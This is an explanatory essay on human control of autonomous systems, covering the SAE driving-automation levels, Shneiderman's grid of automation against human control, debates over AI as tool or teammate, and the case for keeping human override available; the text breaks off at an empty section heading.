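# Human control in autonomous systems: when machines may act alone and when people must be able to take over

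## Automation, human control and the levels of driving automation

In the study of autonomous systems, human control means a person's power to direct a machine that can act by itself, to stop it, or to replace its action with another. Suppose a car with some form of automated driving reaches a crossroads where the light is red but a police officer is waving traffic through. A competent human driver would follow the officer, but in this car either the automated system or a person might make that decision.

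When an officer directs traffic at a junction, the driver of an automated car may be the person in the driver's seat, if there is one. It may also be the car's software, working from choices that engineers made years earlier, or an employee of the company that runs the car, who is watching the junction through its cameras from an office. The officer does not count as a driver of any kind in the industry's vocabulary. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind the familiar "levels" of self-driving, describes a very similar case in which an officer announces over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a stop sign. That officer only creates conditions for the car to sense, and someone or something else still has to do the driving.

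### Three things that are easy to confuse

How much a machine does, how much a person can direct it, and how reliably the two together get the job done are separate matters. They need not rise and fall together, although people often talk as if they do. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the brakes faster than any driver could, and the car stops well even though the driver has no control over the individual pulses. A car with no electronic aids leaves everything to the driver, but the driver may be drunk and drive unsafely.

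A system can also give people a means of control that they are not ready to use. Most cars with automated steering have an override, a way for a person to stop the automation or replace its action with another. The driver overrides the steering by braking or turning the wheel, but this ability is of little use while the driver is reading a phone.

### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand sorts systems by where a person stands in the chain from sensing to action, which engineers call the loop.

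In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must act or approve before the system proceeds. SAE International describes a parking feature that works this way. The driver gets out near the parking space and holds down a button on the key fob, and the car moves into the space only while the button is held. If a dog walks into the car's path, the driver releases the button and the car stops.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, a car on a motorway steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches. The driver sees the gap closing too fast in a bend and brakes.

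When a human is out of the loop, nobody is involved between the trigger and the action. An airbag, for example, inflates before anyone could approve or stop it. The people who designed and tested it did their work before the crash.

People debating autonomous weapons use the same phrases to distinguish weapons that a person must set off, weapons that a person can only call back, and weapons that need no human involvement. The phrases are coarse, though, because they leave out how long a person has to object and what the person learns afterwards.

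### Ten levels and four stages

An older and finer scale comes from work on a quite different machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, with their mechanical arms and sensors, for jobs such as searching the sea floor and recovering objects. Their scale has ten levels, and four of them give the shape of the whole:

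- Level 1: the computer offers no help, and the person takes every decision and action.
- Level 5: the computer suggests a course of action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer allows the person a limited time to veto, and then goes ahead automatically.
- Level 10: the computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

At Levels 2 to 4, the computer only proposes actions. It offers a complete set of options at Level 2, a short list at Level 3 and a single suggestion at Level 4. At Levels 7 to 9, it acts by itself. It always reports what it did at Level 7, reports if asked at Level 8, and reports only if it decides to at Level 9.

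Levels 5 and 6 differ only slightly on paper, but the difference reverses what happens when the driver does not respond. If the car at the crossroads shows the driver an on-screen proposal to pass the red light and the driver does nothing, the car stays where it is at Level 5 but goes through at Level 6.

The list became influential, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken its levels more seriously than expected. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that putting human control and automation at opposite ends of a single scale makes every gain in one look like a loss of the other.

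Also in 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a refinement by dividing the work into four stages: getting information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a single number for a whole machine may not show these differences. At the crossroads, getting information means detecting a red light and a moving arm. Analysis means working out that the arm belongs to a police officer and that the gesture means "go". Good cameras help detect the arm but don't help interpret the gesture. The decision is to pass the light, and the action is to accelerate.

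Another of SAE International's examples shows how people and machines can divide the stages between them. A driverless car detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and stops. A remote employee looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. The car gathers the information and does the driving, while the employee supplies the analysis and, in effect, the decision.

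### SAE Levels 0 to 5

The scale in general use for cars comes from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. SAE first issued the standard in 2014, and the current text dates from April 2021. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as today's prevalent scheme. An international committee has been working on a successor since August 2023, according to the project's entry at DIN, the German standards institute, titled *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

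J3016 sorts driving features by which tasks the person does and which the system does. Driving here means the moment-to-moment work of steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road and responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It doesn't include choosing the destination or departure time. The standard treats the fallback as a separate task. When the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle, someone or something must either keep driving or bring the car to a safe stop.

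| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Where the feature works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Driver, when the system signals or the car plainly fails | Set conditions |
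| 4: high automation (driverless car) | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Any road conditions that a human driver could manage |

Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only for a moment, and J3016 counts only sustained automation. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the vehicle ahead, is Level 1, and so is a steering aid that keeps the car in the middle of its lane. Kim and colleagues point out that a driver who uses both at once is at Level 2.

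The main division in the scale is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the driver may not need to use their hands or feet but is still driving. The system recognises only some of what happens on the road, and the driver must notice and handle the rest. At Level 3 the system also monitors the road, so the driver may look away. SAE International makes the same distinction by calling Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving".

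A Level 3 driver must be in a state to notice the car's signal, or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre, and take over, but need not monitor the car. The standard calls this being receptive. SAE International compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which people notice and respond to even if they have not been monitoring it.

Another break, between Levels 3 and 4, concerns the fallback. Level 3 depends on a qualified person being ready to drive. Level 4 does not, so anyone aboard is a passenger, and there may be nobody aboard. Some organizations have dropped the numbers and kept only these two breaks. Kim and colleagues describe a scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute with three modes for the public: assisted, automated and autonomous driving.

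A person's power to switch the system off also changes between Levels 3 and 4. Up to Level 3, the system must disengage immediately when the driver requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, it may delay disengaging, and the standard allows designers to prevent the people in the car from taking over at all if that lowers the risk of a crash.

A level of driving automation applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car, so one vehicle can pass through several levels in a single trip. The level describes the roles that the design gives the person and the system, whatever they actually do, so a driver who neglects the road under cruise control is still the driver. It does not measure safety or settle who is legally responsible for a crash. The standard describes its levels as "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different arrangements without ranking them, although Kim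 and colleagues note that people still treat them as a ranking. Kim and colleagues also cite a finding that, before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

### Limits, takeover requests and safe stops

The "set conditions" in the table are called the operational design domain. They include the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other circumstances for which the maker designed the system. The domain can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

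A domain can be limited by road conditions as well as by location. In another example, a Level 3 motorway system needs visible lane markings. When the markings fade for a short stretch, the system relies on its digital map and the path of the car in front until they return. When they later fade for longer, it issues a takeover request, the signal that the driver must resume driving (J3016 calls this a "request to intervene"). A Level 3 system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. In SAE International's example of a radar sensor failure, the car slows down during those seconds while the driver gets ready.

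If the trip cannot continue, the aim is to reach a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Up to Level 3, the driver is responsible for reaching it. Some Level 3 cars can do so themselves in certain conditions, such as when there is a clear hard shoulder beside them, but they cannot guarantee it everywhere. If the driver never responds, a Level 3 car may stop in its lane. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. In SAE International's example, a driverless car with a fault turns on its hazard lights, moves to the side of the road, parks and calls for assistance. A stop in the traffic lane is less desirable but can also be a minimal risk condition.

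Who must respond to the officer at the crossroads depends on the car's level of automation. At Level 2 the driver must, overriding the car if it brakes for the red light. Level 3 systems have mostly kept to motorways and similar roads, which have no traffic lights, but the standard gives a similar example in which emergency workers are sending traffic off a freeway because of a serious crash. The system issues a takeover request, and the person in the driver's seat drives down the exit. At Level 4 nobody in the car has to do anything. Either the software interprets the officer's gesture correctly, with or without help from remote staff, or the car stops and stays there.

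### What is on the road in late 2026

Most commercial activity is at Level 2. Mercedes-Benz sells MB.Drive Assist Pro, which assists the driver from the start of a trip to its destination. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, reports that drivers can nudge the car through situations that other systems could not handle, and calls it "Level 2++". J3016 defines no such level. However much a system does, it remains at Level 2 as long as the driver must watch the road. Letting drivers take their hands off the wheel does not by itself raise the level. Hands-free driving is spreading quickly, and BMW's Highway Assistant will reach 21 countries by the end of the year, according to Boeriu (2026), in *BMW Hands-Free Driving Expands To 21 Countries And 360,000 Kilometers*.

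Level 3 is much rarer, and it has become less available in Europe. BMW introduced a Level 3 option for its 7 Series in March 2024, for 6,000 euros. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, drivers could turn to other activities on motorways with physically separated lanes, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. BMW left the option out of the revised 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz had already retreated from Level 3 with its new S-Class. Padeanu (2026) writes in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW blames weak demand and is continuing development.

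China is slowly moving the other way. Its government granted the first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and is preparing a second batch, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). The Level 3 system in one approved car, Changan's Deepal SL03, works only in congested traffic, within a single lane, on designated expressways in the city of Chongqing, according to *我国L3级自动驾驶准入车型有哪些* (2026), by the Chinese motoring column 汽车视点. Faster systems are still being tested, including one from BYD that has a permit for Level 3 tests at 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

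Level 4 cars are offered as taxis, so passengers hire them instead of buying them. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, carries paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and other cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that a driverless service has also just opened on the Las Vegas Strip and that fleets are growing on three continents. The maker defines the operational design domain, including where the car may drive, but a regulator can permit less, and in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to auto connected car news (2026).

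## Shneiderman's case for high automation with high human control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, used to teach the view of automation that he now opposes. The first edition of his textbook, *Designing the User Interface*, advised designers in 1986 to balance automation and human control, but the sixth edition, in 2016, advised them to ensure human control while increasing automation. *Designing for Increased Autonomy & Human Control* (Shneiderman, 2021), presented to a workshop on intelligent vehicles, shows the earlier advice as a line with human control at one end and automation at the other, and the later advice as two axes, one for each.

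Shneiderman's 2020 paper argues against the idea that more automation always means less human control. He traces this idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation and objects that the SAE levels repeated it for cars. He also thinks that putting automation and control on a single scale makes full autonomy look like the goal. Dividing the work into four stages does not fix this, in his view, because the stages still seem to lead towards automating everything.

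Other people's experience supports this criticism. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that levels of autonomy had been an unproductive basis for planning development. The roboticist Robin Murphy has a "law" that robots always fall short of the autonomy their designers wanted, leaving too few ways to coordinate with the people who must then deal with the problem.

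The charge is only partly fair to SAE's standard. The standard does not rank its levels, but its rules on switching off the automation do contain a trade-off, because people at Level 4 no longer have the right to take over immediately.

### Two axes and four quadrants

Shneiderman's grid plots automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical axis, each running from low to high. His examples fall into four quadrants.

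| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Camera, lift |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

A phone camera shows the picture that the user would get by pressing the button. It sets the aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user moves, zooms and chooses when to take the picture. If the autofocus settles on a bush instead of the person just behind it, the user can tap the person on the screen to refocus.

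Lifts once had human operators. Now a passenger presses a button, which lights up to confirm the request, and watches the floor numbers change. The automation opens the doors only at a floor and decides where each lift should wait if a building has several. Firefighters and removal crews can override it. Shneiderman concludes from such cases that interfaces should always show people the state of the machine, let them act in small steps that they can undo, and acknowledge each step.

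A bicycle or a piano belongs in the top left because people want the skill itself. They may use a computer to train or to review how they did, but a machine that rode or played for them would defeat the purpose. The bottom left holds simple devices that run with little help from a computer or a person. These include land mines, so a device can be low on both axes and still be dangerous.

In the bottom right, people have little control because they have no time to use it. Shneiderman accepts full computer control here, provided there is very careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring once the product is in wide use. Long before he drew the grid, *Human Responsibility for Autonomous Agents* (Shneiderman, 2007) gave airbags and pacemakers as cases that need a rapid automatic reaction. The quadrant also includes routine tasks that engineers understand well, such as changing gear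 or controlling a skid on an ordinary road.

So the goal in the 2020 paper is "often, but not always" the top right quadrant. Shneiderman reserves it for complex tasks that engineers understand poorly and people carry out in varying conditions. He expects the computer to take over more control as conditions become more standard, as in a lift shaft.

Readers have sometimes attributed a stronger claim to Shneiderman. A reply to him in *Maintaining Control Over AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2021) credits him with a compelling case that humans must "always maintain control over the technologies they create". His own wording had moved in that direction by then. The 2020 paper lists defensive weapons among the systems that leave no time for human intervention, but in *Human-Centered AI*, the Issues essay that prompted the reply, he writes that no weapon should be fully autonomous,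 even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong.

### Too much automation and too much human control

Shneiderman marks two edges of the grid as dangerous. One is the far right, where automation is excessive. His main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automatic flight-control system out of the pilots' manual. Another is the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot.

Excessive human control lies along the top edge, where people are free to make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman approves of devices that prevent this. An ignition interlock tests a driver's breath and keeps the car from starting if the driver is drunk. On some railways, an automatic system stops train drivers from taking curves too fast. Pilots can engage reverse thrust only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. A self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked above 600 degrees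 Fahrenheit.

In each of these cases the machine overrules a person, and Shneiderman thinks it should. He regards most "human mistakes" as failures of design. He therefore does not defend human control in general, and his position needs a rule for deciding when a person has too much freedom to act, but the 2020 paper offers only examples.

### Four designs for a pain pump

The paper's most detailed example is patient-controlled analgesia, in which patients who have had surgery or have severe cancer decide when to take pain medication. Shneiderman describes a design for each quadrant.

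A plain morphine drip, in the bottom left, delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals. Neither the patient nor a computer adjusts it.

In the bottom-right design, a machine varies the dose by time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. The patient has almost no say in the dose, and the sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels, which is an important gap.

In the top left quadrant, the patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose. To prevent overdoses, an interlock blocks further doses, typically for six to ten minutes, and caps the total over one to four hours.

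The top-right design keeps the trigger and adds automation. Sensors and machine learning choose a dose suited to the patient and the disease, and prevent an overdose. The device explains how it works and why there is a limit. A control centre in the hospital monitors hundreds of pumps, handles power cuts and other failures, and collects data for the next model.

The last design looks better than the others, mainly because the patient supplies the one thing the sensors cannot detect. But the patient can only choose when to ask for a dose, while the pump controls whether to give one and how much. Some of the human control that makes this design "high" belongs to staff in the control centre, whom the patient may never meet. The grid's single axis for human control does not show who has that control.

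### Reliable, safe and trustworthy

Shneiderman wants systems that combine high automation with high human control to be reliable, safe and trustworthy, and he ties each of these qualities to a different group of people.

Engineers make a system reliable by testing it against accepted benchmarks, continually checking the quality of its data, and building in an audit trail, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that they can reconstruct a failure. Managers make it safe by running an organisation in which staff report problems and near misses and somebody acts on the reports. Trustworthiness comes from outside the company, through regulators, professional bodies, auditors, insurers and product-testing organisations. Shneiderman prefers "trustworthy" to "trusted" because people trust some systems that do not deserve it.

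Shneiderman models outside oversight on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft, ship, train and car accidents. In Issues in Science and Technology, he calls a national board for algorithms appealing but thinks it is more realistic for existing agencies to improve their own investigations.

These institutions give people slower control than an override does. A flight recorder cannot stop a crash, but it can help engineers prevent later ones. People control airbags only in this slower way. A car company could have excellent audit trails and still leave the person in the driver's seat unable to act in traffic.

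### Tools or teammates

Shneiderman prefers to call a computer a "supertool" and insists that it is not a teammate, collaborator or partner. In Issues in Science and Technology, he reverses the familiar phrase "human in the loop", writing "Humans in the group; computers in the loop." One of his reasons is that people and computers are good at different things, and a designer who imagines a colleague may neglect what computers do unusually well, such as running complex algorithms or showing a large amount of information at once. His other reason is that he thinks only people can bear responsibility.

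Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the dispute to two proposals from the early 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose abilities complement their own, while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to extend their users' abilities. Tong places Shneiderman firmly in Engelbart's tradition.

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Shneiderman and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab disagreed publicly about whether people would want to hand over work to software agents. Maes was building agents that learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf without waiting for instructions. One of her examples was a program that sells second-hand goods. The owner of a music CD asks for $12 and allows the program to go as low as $9 over two months, and the program haggles with the buyers' programs.

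Maes argued that people would have to delegate to agents because they were overloaded, the web was vast, disorderly and always changing, and its new users had little training. She compared an agent to a car mechanic. She would not repair her own engine even with perfect instructions, and she did not mind leaving the details to someone else if the car came back working. She still thought users needed to understand an agent and be able to take control when they wanted to.

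Shneiderman answered that users want to feel they did the job themselves, and that lifelike agents mislead designers and weaken users' sense of responsibility. He conceded what he called half a point. A system could adapt "below the table" as long as its behaviour stayed predictable above it. His example was a car engine, which adjusts itself to temperature and fuel mixture while the driver just presses the accelerator. This concession comes close to the top right of his later grid, because much of the work is automated while a person still gives the directions.

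Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague used it to take pictures during their debate, and almost all of them came out blurred because the colleague did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman and Maes published the story beside the transcript. In it, Shneiderman divides the blame among himself, for not explaining the camera; the colleague who used it; and perhaps the manufacturer, for giving too little feedback. He does not blame the camera. The story supports his view of responsibility, but it also shows that a device he later classed as high in both automation and human control can leave an untrained user with very little control.

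The case for human-AI teaming rests partly on what teams of people can do. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of military AI, starts from the finding that teams can fill several roles at once and do what no single member could. Its committee wanted AI that works well as a teammate. Tsamados (2024), drawing on examples from defence and security, argues that control comes from people and machines acting together, and that the idea of a human supervising a machine describes it poorly.

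The idea of a team is hard to extend from people to software. Team members need a shared understanding of the task, which suggests that their goals match. *'Human-AI Teaming'*, a review of the National Academies' report, cites the committee's own remark that nobody is sure what it means for goals to align.

The concrete arrangements that advocates of teaming describe tend to resemble Shneiderman's. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) imagines a system that warns of coming repairs and joins the staff meeting to justify its warnings and suggest what to do. It might also coordinate the repair date, but people would make the final decision. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, calls AI both a tool and a possible collaborator, provided that people keep the leading role and ultimate authority. Both sides therefore leave the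 final decision to a person, but they differ on whether the machine may take the initiative, argue and negotiate before that decision is made.

Performance figures do not settle whether AI should be treated as a teammate or a supertool. According to Tong, people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone at judgements and decisions, and better at creating content. The finding on decisions weakens the expectation that a team will outperform its members, but it weakens the case for the supertool equally, because a person who consults an AI before deciding is in the same position whether the AI is a tool or a teammate.

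Shneiderman still holds this position firmly. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a March message to his mailing list, Shneiderman (2026) says that people have intentions and a computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He applies this to chatbots. ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users do not know about, so he proposes a panel of visible controls that would let people see and change the choices. The information scientist Chirag Shah, whose reply he prints, likes the word "supertool" and agrees that AI has no agency of its own, but thinks "just a tool" plays down the effects. Shah argues that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe and weaken their wish to learn, because companies deploy these systems as if they had agency.

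### Whether the two axes are independent

The framework depends on being able to raise automation without lowering human control. The two axes are independent only under certain conditions, though Tong describes them as independent.

At the crossroads with the red light and the police officer, the driver and the software may disagree about whether the car should go or wait, but only one of them can have the final say. If "human control" meant the share of such decisions in which a person has the final say, and "automation" meant the share in which the machine has it, the two would always add up to 100 per cent. A person who decided 30 per cent of them would leave 70 per cent to the machine. More automation would then always mean less human control, as on the one-dimensional scale that Shneiderman wanted to leave.

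His grid avoids this because it defines automation as how much of the work the machine does. The phone camera does all the focusing, but the user can override it with one tap, so a machine can do most of the work while a person stays in control. The person stays in control only if they have time to step in and know that something is wrong. An airbag inflates too fast for anyone to step in, and the blurred photographs of 1997 show what happens when people don't know that something is wrong.

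The other way to have both high automation and high human control is to divide the decisions. A photographer has full control over what to photograph and when, and the camera has full control over the aperture. The photographer doesn't give up any decision they wanted to make.

Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, moves towards this answer by describing four types of control.

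- **Degree.** People choose how much help they want. A driver can use the automated parking feature or park without it, and cruise control helps a driver manage the car's speed.
- **Sharing.** People control some features and the computer controls others. In satellite navigation, the user sets the destination and departure time, the software works out routes, and the user picks one.
- **Time frames.** The machine has control from moment to moment and people have it over longer periods. The Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves, while controllers on Earth decide where they should explore.
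- **Evolution.** The division changes as a device improves. Early automatic gearboxes worked badly, and over several decades engineers made them better than most drivers at changing gear.

Shneiderman uses "shared control" to mean splitting a job into parts, whereas engineers usually mean two parties acting on the same thing at once, as when a driver and a steering aid both turn the wheel.

The grid's main omissions were how people and machines share control and the time frames over which they act. Aviation has four layers of control that work on different time frames and rarely conflict. Automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the aircraft from minute to minute, controllers and airline managers change flight plans by the hour, and managers use flight recorder data to plan maintenance by the week. More engine automation doesn't reduce the maintenance planners' control,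 and it may give them better data.

Degree also helps, but it does so by dividing control between settings. The driver decides in advance which parts of a trip to hand over, and then has less control of those parts until the next chance to take them back.

The change from manual to automatic gearboxes fits Shneiderman's argument least well, because in this one task more automation did mean less human control. Drivers gave up a decision that they used to make many times on every trip. Most of them were glad to, and they can still take control on a steep hill or an icy road.

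None of the four types establishes whether the person or the machine should prevail when they conflict. Shneiderman warns that people should be able to override the machine, but also that the machine should sometimes prevent people from doing something dangerous. He asks whether cars should be unable to exceed the speed limit by more than 20 miles per hour. Such a cap would prevent many deaths, but it would also stop a parent who is rushing an injured child to hospital. He calls the choice difficult and asks readers whether they would buy such a car. Control cannot be divided between the parent and the car in this case, because the car either speeds up when the parent presses the accelerator or does not.

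### Five driving tasks

Shneiderman would rather talk about "safe-driving" than self-driving cars, and he thinks designers should decide about automation task by task. He gives five examples and says there are dozens.

| Task | The person | The automation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and changing the route | Mostly decides | Shows the choices |
| Responding to emergency vehicles | Has full control | Has no part |
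| Parking | Chooses whether to use the feature | Can do most of the work |
| Controlling speed | Selects the speed | Cruise control holds it |
| Following a lane | Hands the task over in suitable conditions | Keeps the car in its lane or in a convoy |

The second row covers the officer at the crossroads. Shneiderman gives this task entirely to the human driver because emergency crews work in unpredictable circumstances and drivers may have to follow a police officer's hand signals or spoken commands. He therefore disapproves of manufacturers that leave out the steering wheel and brake pedal.

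This division is clear in a table that gives each task its own row, but on a real trip the tasks arrive together. A car may be keeping its lane and speed without help when an ambulance comes up behind it. Responding to the ambulance is a third task, which the driver cannot do without taking back the first two. Dividing control by task therefore comes to depend on handing over control in time, and how well that works depends on how ready the driver is at that moment. Shneiderman acknowledges the problem in his 2020 paper and lists two difficulties that he leaves unsolved: people find it hard to stay vigilant when they have little to do, and they lose skills that they may need when the automation fails.

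### From the car of 1980 to the car of 2040

Shneiderman also places whole cars on the grid. A 1980 car has modest automation and high human control. The self-driving cars of 2020 have high automation and inadequate human control. He hopes that cars will be high on both axes by 2040 and avoid both danger zones.

The point for 2020 on the grid is hard to interpret because the same position can represent two different faults. The paper's main example of advanced automation at the time is Tesla's Autopilot, which a driver could override at any moment. If human control was inadequate in such a car, it was because the driver wasn't paying enough attention to override it. A car with no pedals would sit in the same place on the grid, but there the driver has no power to override.

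Shneiderman expects progress to come in small steps. For example, collision avoidance slows a car as it approaches the vehicle in front, and manufacturers improve it as they learn from experience. The NZ Herald reported in 2020 that Toyota's Guardian research project had a similar aim, which was to help drivers, including older ones, without replacing them. Shneiderman was more doubtful about cars in which passengers could read or sleep, and thought they might not arrive within the next decade. Driverless taxis have since made such trips ordinary in parts of several cities.

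Shneiderman expects that as safety features improve, drivers will need less control and regional centres will have more. He compares these centres to air traffic control. Each would manage the flow of thousands of cars, track near misses and adjust speed limits to suit the weather. Better roads and communication between vehicles would also improve safety.

The proposal follows his time frames, with the car acting within milliseconds and the centre over minutes or hours. The centre's job differs from that of remote staff who help a single driverless car out of difficulty. Staff at the centre exercise real control over traffic when they lower the speed limit in fog, but they cannot brake for a child, and none of them is watching the officer at the crossroads. The proposal also changes who holds control. The driver of 2040 would have less of it than the driver of 1980, so the car can still rank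 high on the vertical axis only if the centre's control counts as well.

### Novelty and measurement

Missy Cummings, who directed Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Laboratory, used Shneiderman's work on interfaces in her classes. But in a 2020 NZ Herald article, she said his two-dimensional model was not the new perspective he thought it was. She thought how closely people and machines work together should depend on uncertainty and on the seriousness of the outcome. Robin Murphy, whose law Shneiderman cites, broadly agreed with him. She saw "some imperfections" in the model but knew of nothing better.

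Cummings has reason to question the grid's originality. Under the four-stage account of 2000, a designer could already automate a system's sensing and leave the decisions to a person, and Shneiderman had described automation under a user's direction in 1997. The grid mostly adds a way of seeing the choice. This can still be useful, because a designer looking at the grid may ask how to add a control instead of how far to go along a single line toward full automation.

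A more serious weakness is that nobody can say exactly where a system belongs on the grid. The framework lacks objective measures of control and autonomy, which Shneiderman names as an important direction for research. His slides for vehicle engineers include spelling correction among the supertools, while Tong puts a word processor with a spell-checker low on both axes. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the quadrant with high automation and low human control as a problem designers should avoid, but Shneiderman places airbags and pacemakers there and does not object to them.

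Guest (2026) goes further and doubts that the label "human-centred" distinguishes some AI from the rest. *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* argues that AI always involves human thinking, so all AI is human-centred in some sense. Guest focuses instead on how a device changes people's mental work, which it may enhance, replace harmlessly or displace harmfully. One of her examples is the alarm clock, which took over the job of the knocker-upper, a person who went from house to house waking workers. Shneiderman's grid also includes a clock, as a simple device in the bottom left, but doesn't show that a person's job was lost.

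*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) accepts that high automation and high human control can go together, but classes Shneiderman's framework as a programme that leaves others to explain the mechanism. The paper offers an account of how a person and a machine achieve both. Designers could use this account to decide what to look for in a car, but it would not give them a number for how much control the driver has.

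## The case that people must be able to take control at all times

Shneiderman accepts that nobody can control an airbag while it inflates. A stricter view is that people must be able to take control at all times, even when the automation has failed without any sign. Banks, Shaw and Large take this view of partly automated cars in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, concluding that the driver must stay in the loop throughout.

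One of their cases is the crash that killed a Tesla driver in Florida in May 2016. The car was on Autopilot when a lorry's trailer crossed its path. The emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake, and the driver did nothing to avoid the trailer. During the 37-minute journey, the car had detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

The argument for the stricter view has four premises and a conclusion:

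1. Engineers measure a system's reliability in conditions that it has already met.
2. The system can leave those conditions without detecting the change.
3. If people can take control only while the automation is healthy, or only after it warns them, they will lack control when they need it.
4. People can handle some of the situations that defeat the automation.
5. Therefore human control must work throughout, whatever state the automation is in.

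### What a good record proves

Banks and colleagues cite a calculation that an automated car would have to drive 725,000 miles without a crash before anyone could be 99 per cent confident that it crashes less often than human drivers do. For fatal crashes alone, the distance is 300 million miles. If human drivers crash *r* times per mile, a car that is no better has a probability of about e^(−*rn*) of covering *n* miles without a crash. That probability falls to 1 per cent when *n* reaches 4.6/*r*, so the 725,000-mile figure corresponds to one human crash in about 157,000 miles.

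The formula doesn't account for road conditions, so its result holds only if the test miles are representative of future driving. A million miles without incident in dry sunshine reveal little about how a car will handle snow. Driverless taxis passed 725,000 miles long ago, but their record covers only the places and weather in which they have driven.

Engineers have evidence besides mileage. They can cause faults deliberately on a test rig or work out in advance what each failure would do. Human driving records, like those of machines, come only from conditions already met. That limit is therefore no reason to prefer a person to a machine unless the two tend to fail in different situations.

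### Failures that nobody announces

A system can go wrong without any part of it breaking, and a fault detector would not catch the error. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

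Designers can catch some errors by adding redundancy. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) describes aircraft systems in which three processors do the same calculation and the system excludes any processor whose result differs. This works well when a processor breaks. It would not help with a program that identifies wolves by responding to snow, because all three copies would make the same error.

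Warnings can fail too. Billings cites two airliner accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, in which the crews had apparently not checked that their aircraft were set up correctly for take-off. The device that should have warned them failed in both cases. Its makers had intended it as a backup to the crew's own check, but after years of good service such devices had in practice become the main safeguard.

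The third premise is almost true by definition when a single fault disables both the automation and the means of taking over. It is weaker when the two are separate. For example, a driver using Level 3 automation can press the brake whether or not the car has issued a takeover request, but the driver may be reading and depend on the request to know when to pay attention.

### From some rescues to a general rule

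Billings argued in 1991 that people should stay in charge of aircraft because they can pick out a signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and form abstract ideas. He thought computers could respond well to new situations only in narrow, well-understood fields. That comparison is less accurate now, but the case for human control still holds if a person sometimes succeeds where the particular machine in use has failed.

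One of his examples of an unpredictable failure occurred near Sioux City in 1989, when a United Airlines DC-10 lost an engine and, as a result, all hydraulic power. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and most of the people on board survived the crash landing.

Such rescues support the fourth premise but don't establish the conclusion, because a control that lets one crew save an aircraft may let another crash one that was working properly. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that keeping the control available prevents more harm than its use causes. Whether this is true may depend on the machine, and only counting helpful and harmful interventions can determine it.

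### Three meanings of "at all times"

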